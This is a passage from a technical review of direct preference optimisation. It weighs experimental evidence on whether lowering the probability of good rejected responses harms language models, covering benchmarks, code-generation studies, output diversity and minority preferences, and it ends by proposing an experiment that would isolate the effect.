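The methods described so far keep good rejected responses probable, which is worth the trouble only if losing them makes a model worse. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest that the loss "might be insignificant". Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Most prompts have many good answers.
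2. Lowering the probability of a few good answers leaves the model able to write the others.
3. A bad chosen response does more damage, because the probability it gains comes partly from good answers.

They also take for granted that a user needs only one good answer at a time.

Losing the exact text of a long rejected response makes no practical difference to users. If the tokens of a 300-token answer have an average probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so nobody would have seen that text again anyway. Users can notice a loss only if the model stops giving a whole kind of answer, such as advice to use oxygen bleach on a wine stain.

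Morimura and colleagues compare the two kinds of damage by calculating how far one training step moves each probability. They assume that the gradients of the two log-probabilities are equally long and at right angles. Both log-probabilities then change by the same amount, so a chosen response that is four times as likely as the rejected one gains four times as much probability as the rejected one loses. Yan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same ratio, but they looked at the loss, whereas users are affected by the change in probability.

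The assumptions roughly held for 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" by GPT-2, an early language model. Two answers to the same question probably have more in common than those continuations did, so right angles would be less likely.

Morimura and colleagues propose filtered DPO, which drops a pair if a reward model scores the policy's own answer above the chosen one. On a helpfulness dataset, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3% to 62.8%, with GPT-4o as judge. This supports the claim that bad chosen responses do damage. It doesn't test whether good rejected responses are harmless, because the filter ignores the quality of rejected responses, as they acknowledge.

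### Varying one side of the pair

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, and 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each. A reward model sorted each prompt's responses into best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows averages over three runs, and its AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

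| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| best | worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| best | none (imitation only) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 |

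Pairing "best" with "high" is much like rejecting the 8 in favour of the 9. The "high" responses were good enough to raise the win rate to 30.9% when they were the chosen responses. Rejecting them in every pair still gave a win rate of 33.6%, only 2.9 points lower than rejecting the worst responses. Lowering the quality of the chosen responses from best to low reduced the win rate by 10.7 points.

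The other benchmarks support this conclusion less well. Better rejected responses lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, and worse chosen responses lowered it by 3.4. On IFEval, the drops were 1.4 and 0.9 points. All three scores in the table fall each time the rejected responses improve, although Pan and colleagues report no steady trend. On AlpacaEval, DPO with the second-best response as the rejected one did worse than imitation, which uses no rejected response, but it did better on the other two benchmarks. With a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, the quality of the rejected response made little difference on any benchmark.

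A better rejected response also narrows the gap within the pair, so the model may have had less to learn from. Pan and colleagues varied the gap by replacing only the rejected responses. Narrowing the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 reward points lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, and narrowing it from 4.51 to 1.34 lowered the score by 0.8. Improving both responses by about the same amount raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Better rejected responses therefore did no visible harm when the chosen ones improved with them. Sun and colleagues found that training on exact reward gaps did no better than tuned DPO, which supports the same conclusion.

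The theory that Pan and colleagues offer covers fewer cases than they suggest. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, the DPO optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [P_w(y|x) / P_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here P_w is the share of chosen responses that are y, and P_l is the share of rejected responses that are y. A response that is almost never chosen has a ratio close to zero however often it is rejected, so it hardly matters which bad responses are among the rejected ones. A good response is sometimes chosen, so its ratio can fall further. If it appears among the rejected responses twice as often, its weight at a β of 0.1 falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

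They also prove that DPO comes close to imitating the chosen responses if β is small and the policy generates fresh rejected responses throughout training. The policy generates its likely responses most often, so training lowers each response's probability in proportion to its current value. Normalisation then reverses this reduction, so in this setting being rejected does not lastingly lower the probability of the policy's good responses. The experimental results were roughly consistent with this, with a win rate of 37.6% for this kind of DPO and 35.8% for imitation.

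### What a model learns from weak pairs

Imitation of the chosen responses can't explain the results in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They filtered UltraFeedback so that every chosen response came from a weaker model than the one they trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after imitating the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs instead. In a larger test, the chosen responses came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 1.5 billion. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had built their pairs with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge.

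Geng and colleagues conclude that once the chosen response is about as good as the model's own answers, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They may differ because they started with different models. Pan and colleagues' model had much to gain from copying its chosen responses, while Geng and colleagues' model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

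Training on the contrast between two responses should preserve what they have in common. Geng and colleagues tested this using the number of bold headings in an answer as an artificial measure of quality. Their model averaged 5.9 headings before training and 6.1 after training on pairs in which both responses had three. If two good answers share their merits, rejecting one need not teach the model to avoid those merits.

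When the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Answers with two or three headings are usually fine, but the trained model must rarely have written either. When the loss doesn't limit the margin between chosen and rejected answers, training can greatly exaggerate a slight preference.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 pairs, each with one of its own answers and one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training it to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the score by only 0.7 points, to 63.2, even though the rejected answers were better on average than the chosen ones. This is good evidence that rejecting better answers does little harm,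 at least on benchmarks that score one answer at a time.

### Near misses

The choice of rejected responses matters more in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters to write code. Each model first learned to imitate correct solutions by GPT-4o, then went through DPO on 24,248 further prompts. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. For each model size, only the source of the rejected programs varied.

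In all 18 combinations of model size and smaller Qwen source, programs from the smaller model gave better results than the student's own failures. The table shows some of the results for the 14-billion-parameter student on 5,000 new problems, with four attempts at each.

| Source of rejected programs | Attempts that succeed | Problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO, after the first imitation stage | 60.2% | 72.4% |
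| None, more imitation | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen model with 3 billion parameters | 62.6% | 74.0% |
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 59.6% | 72.3% |
| The student itself, after imitation | 58.2% | 73.7% |

Cai and colleagues also mixed rejected programs from two models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the original 14-billion-parameter model. As the Llama model's share grew from zero to 100%, accuracy rose from 59.73% to 63.28%.

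They suspect that many of the student's failures are near misses. Suppose a program correctly returns the largest number in a list, except that it returns 0 when every number is negative. Most of that program is right, and lowering its probability may also lower the probability of correct programs that resemble it. A weak model's failures probably differ from the right answer in more useful ways.

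Part of the effect depends on how likely the student is to write the rejected program. Cai and colleagues sampled eight candidates per prompt from one small model, then compared training on candidates the student was unlikely to write with training on likely ones. The compared programs passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. When the small model had 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 63.14% after training on the unlikely candidates and 61.88% after training on the likely ones.

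All the rejected programs in this study were wrong, so it concerns near misses rather than good responses. Training against a good response might do more damage, because it has more in common with other good answers. But the student that trained on its own failures didn't lose its ability to find correct solutions. It became less reliable on each attempt, but solved more problems at least once than it had before DPO.

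Using a model's own responses as the rejected ones doesn't always harm it. Pan and colleagues replaced some of their data with rejected responses sampled from the model being trained. Replacing 10% raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any from varying the quality of the rejected responses. They were training a general chat model, which may explain the different result.

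### When the student can never win

A good response is most at risk of losing probability when the training data are built so that it can never be the chosen response. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested this in a re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization, the method of Rosset and colleagues. In each of three rounds, the student model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote five answers per prompt, and the teacher model, GPT-4o, wrote a sixth. GPT-4o rated all six from 0 to 6. The full method paired answers whose ratings clearly differed, regardless of which model wrote them.

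One variant kept only the pairs in which the teacher's answer was rated higher. Another always labelled the teacher's answer as preferred, whatever the ratings. The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts, again with GPT-4o as judge.

| Rule for forming pairs | Against GPT-4o, length-adjusted | Against GPT-4o, unadjusted | Against GPT-4-0613, length-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
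| Any clearly better answer wins | 43.90% | 41.77% | 69.46% |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.16% |
| The teacher always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | 50.30% |

Keeping only the pairs in which the teacher's answer was preferred lowered the student's score by 5.9 points against GPT-4o and 9.3 against the older GPT-4. Always treating the teacher's answer as the winner lowered it by 8.7 and 19.2 points, respectively. In the main run of the full method, the student's average rating passed the teacher's by the third round, so a rule that always favours the teacher probably rejects many answers that are better than the chosen one.

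But the unadjusted win rate does not fall when the teacher always wins. The full method also produced the longest answers, averaging 5,324 characters, and Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the length adjustment works for texts that long. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was the teacher, rater, opponent and judge.

The teacher-only rule also reduces the amount of data. It leaves out every pair that a student answer won, which was about 69% of pairs in the full run. Without those pairs, the student has no examples of its own good answers beating its bad ones. That could lower its score even if training didn't needlessly reduce the probability of any good answer.

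Another test by the same group suggests that losing good rejected responses is harmless. Raising the minimum rating gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1 to 5 lowered the average rating of the rejected answers from 3.70 to 0.92, while the chosen ones stayed near 6. The win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. But the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, so any benefit from removing the better rejected answers may have offset the loss of data.

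### Prompts with few good answers

How much a model can lose without harm depends on how many kinds of good answer a prompt has. Suppose good answers start with 80% of the probability, divided equally among several kinds. Suppose also that training removes one kind, and its probability spreads over the remaining answers, good and bad, in proportion to the probability each already had.

| Kinds of good answer at the start | Probability of a good answer afterwards |
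| --- | --- |
| 20 | 79% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 0% |

The calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response is good and becomes more probable, the total probability of good answers can rise, as it did in the four-response example. The risk of harm is greatest when there are few good answers and the chosen one also loses probability.

Refusals of unsafe requests meet both conditions. They differ in wording, but for this purpose they are nearly one kind of answer. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training mostly on pairs of refusals made the models refuse less often. Other good answers may not remain available if suppression spreads through shared parameters, because training can then lower the probability of many differently worded refusals together.

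In mathematics and code, people usually build preference pairs by checking answers, so a correct solution is rejected only by mistake or because a judge preferred another correct solution. Most good rejected responses therefore come from tasks without a checkable answer, which also tend to have more good answers.

### Variety and minority tastes

Even if a model always has a good answer left, its answers may become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this at each stage of training for Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The next table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the diversity of the base model, the version before supervised fine-tuning.

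| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

In the Instruct model, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that remained after fine-tuning. The Think model had already lost most of its diversity before DPO, so DPO had less to remove. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think model's diversity. The two models also used different preference pairs, so the figures don't measure the effect of DPO alone.

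Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, but the models' correct answers also became less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss across post-training as a whole and counted only correct answers, 38% of it remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on IFEval.

A benchmark can miss this, as the result for stories shows. Sixteen samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while sixteen from either final model amounted to about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the final models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Someone who wants one story is better off, but a writer looking for ideas or a teacher setting the same exercise for thirty pupils may not be.

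People with minority tastes can lose more. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, and the reference policy writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, even the reward optimum gives the detailed answer only 1.7% of the probability. If DPO pushes the margin to twice its correct value, that share falls to 0.03%. Most of the loss in this example comes from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, at a low β, and unlearning makes it worse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that both methods greatly over-represent the majority when people disagree.

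The same applies to the Olmo results. An optimiser with perfect rewards would also make answers more alike, and Karouzos and colleagues did not compare DPO with a method that fits the reward gap. Their measurements show that DPO can reduce variety, but not how much of the reduction comes from pushing good rejected responses down too far. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes how developers select the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. On story-writing tasks it increased diversity at similar quality, so the selection of pairs has some influence on variety.

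### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A decisive test would vary only the quality of the rejected responses and keep the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training settings the same. The rejected responses would be nearly as good as the chosen ones in one run and clearly worse in another. Many people would vote on the quality of each response, because a reward model's errors could obscure the difference.

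The two sets of rejected responses would also have to match in length, the model that generated them, likelihood under the reference policy and similarity to the chosen response. Pan and colleagues came closest to this comparison, but they relied on a reward model's scores and drew their responses from several models. Cai and colleagues matched programs by length and tests passed, but used only incorrect programs.

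Two further training runs could help show whether DPO with good rejected responses does worse because the model unlearns those responses or because it learns less from pairs that are close in quality. The first would train the model to imitate the chosen responses alone. If DPO did worse than this, the good rejected responses would be harming the model, not just giving it too little to learn from. The second would use the same close pairs but stop widening the margin between the two responses once it matched their difference in reward. If this removed the harm, the cause would be that DPO pushes the responses too far apart.

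The evaluation would need to measure the probability of good answers to new prompts, the variety of those answers and the quality of a typical answer. Code would be a practical place to start. One run could use rejected programs that pass every test but are slightly harder to read than the chosen ones, and the other could use rejected programs that fail the tests.
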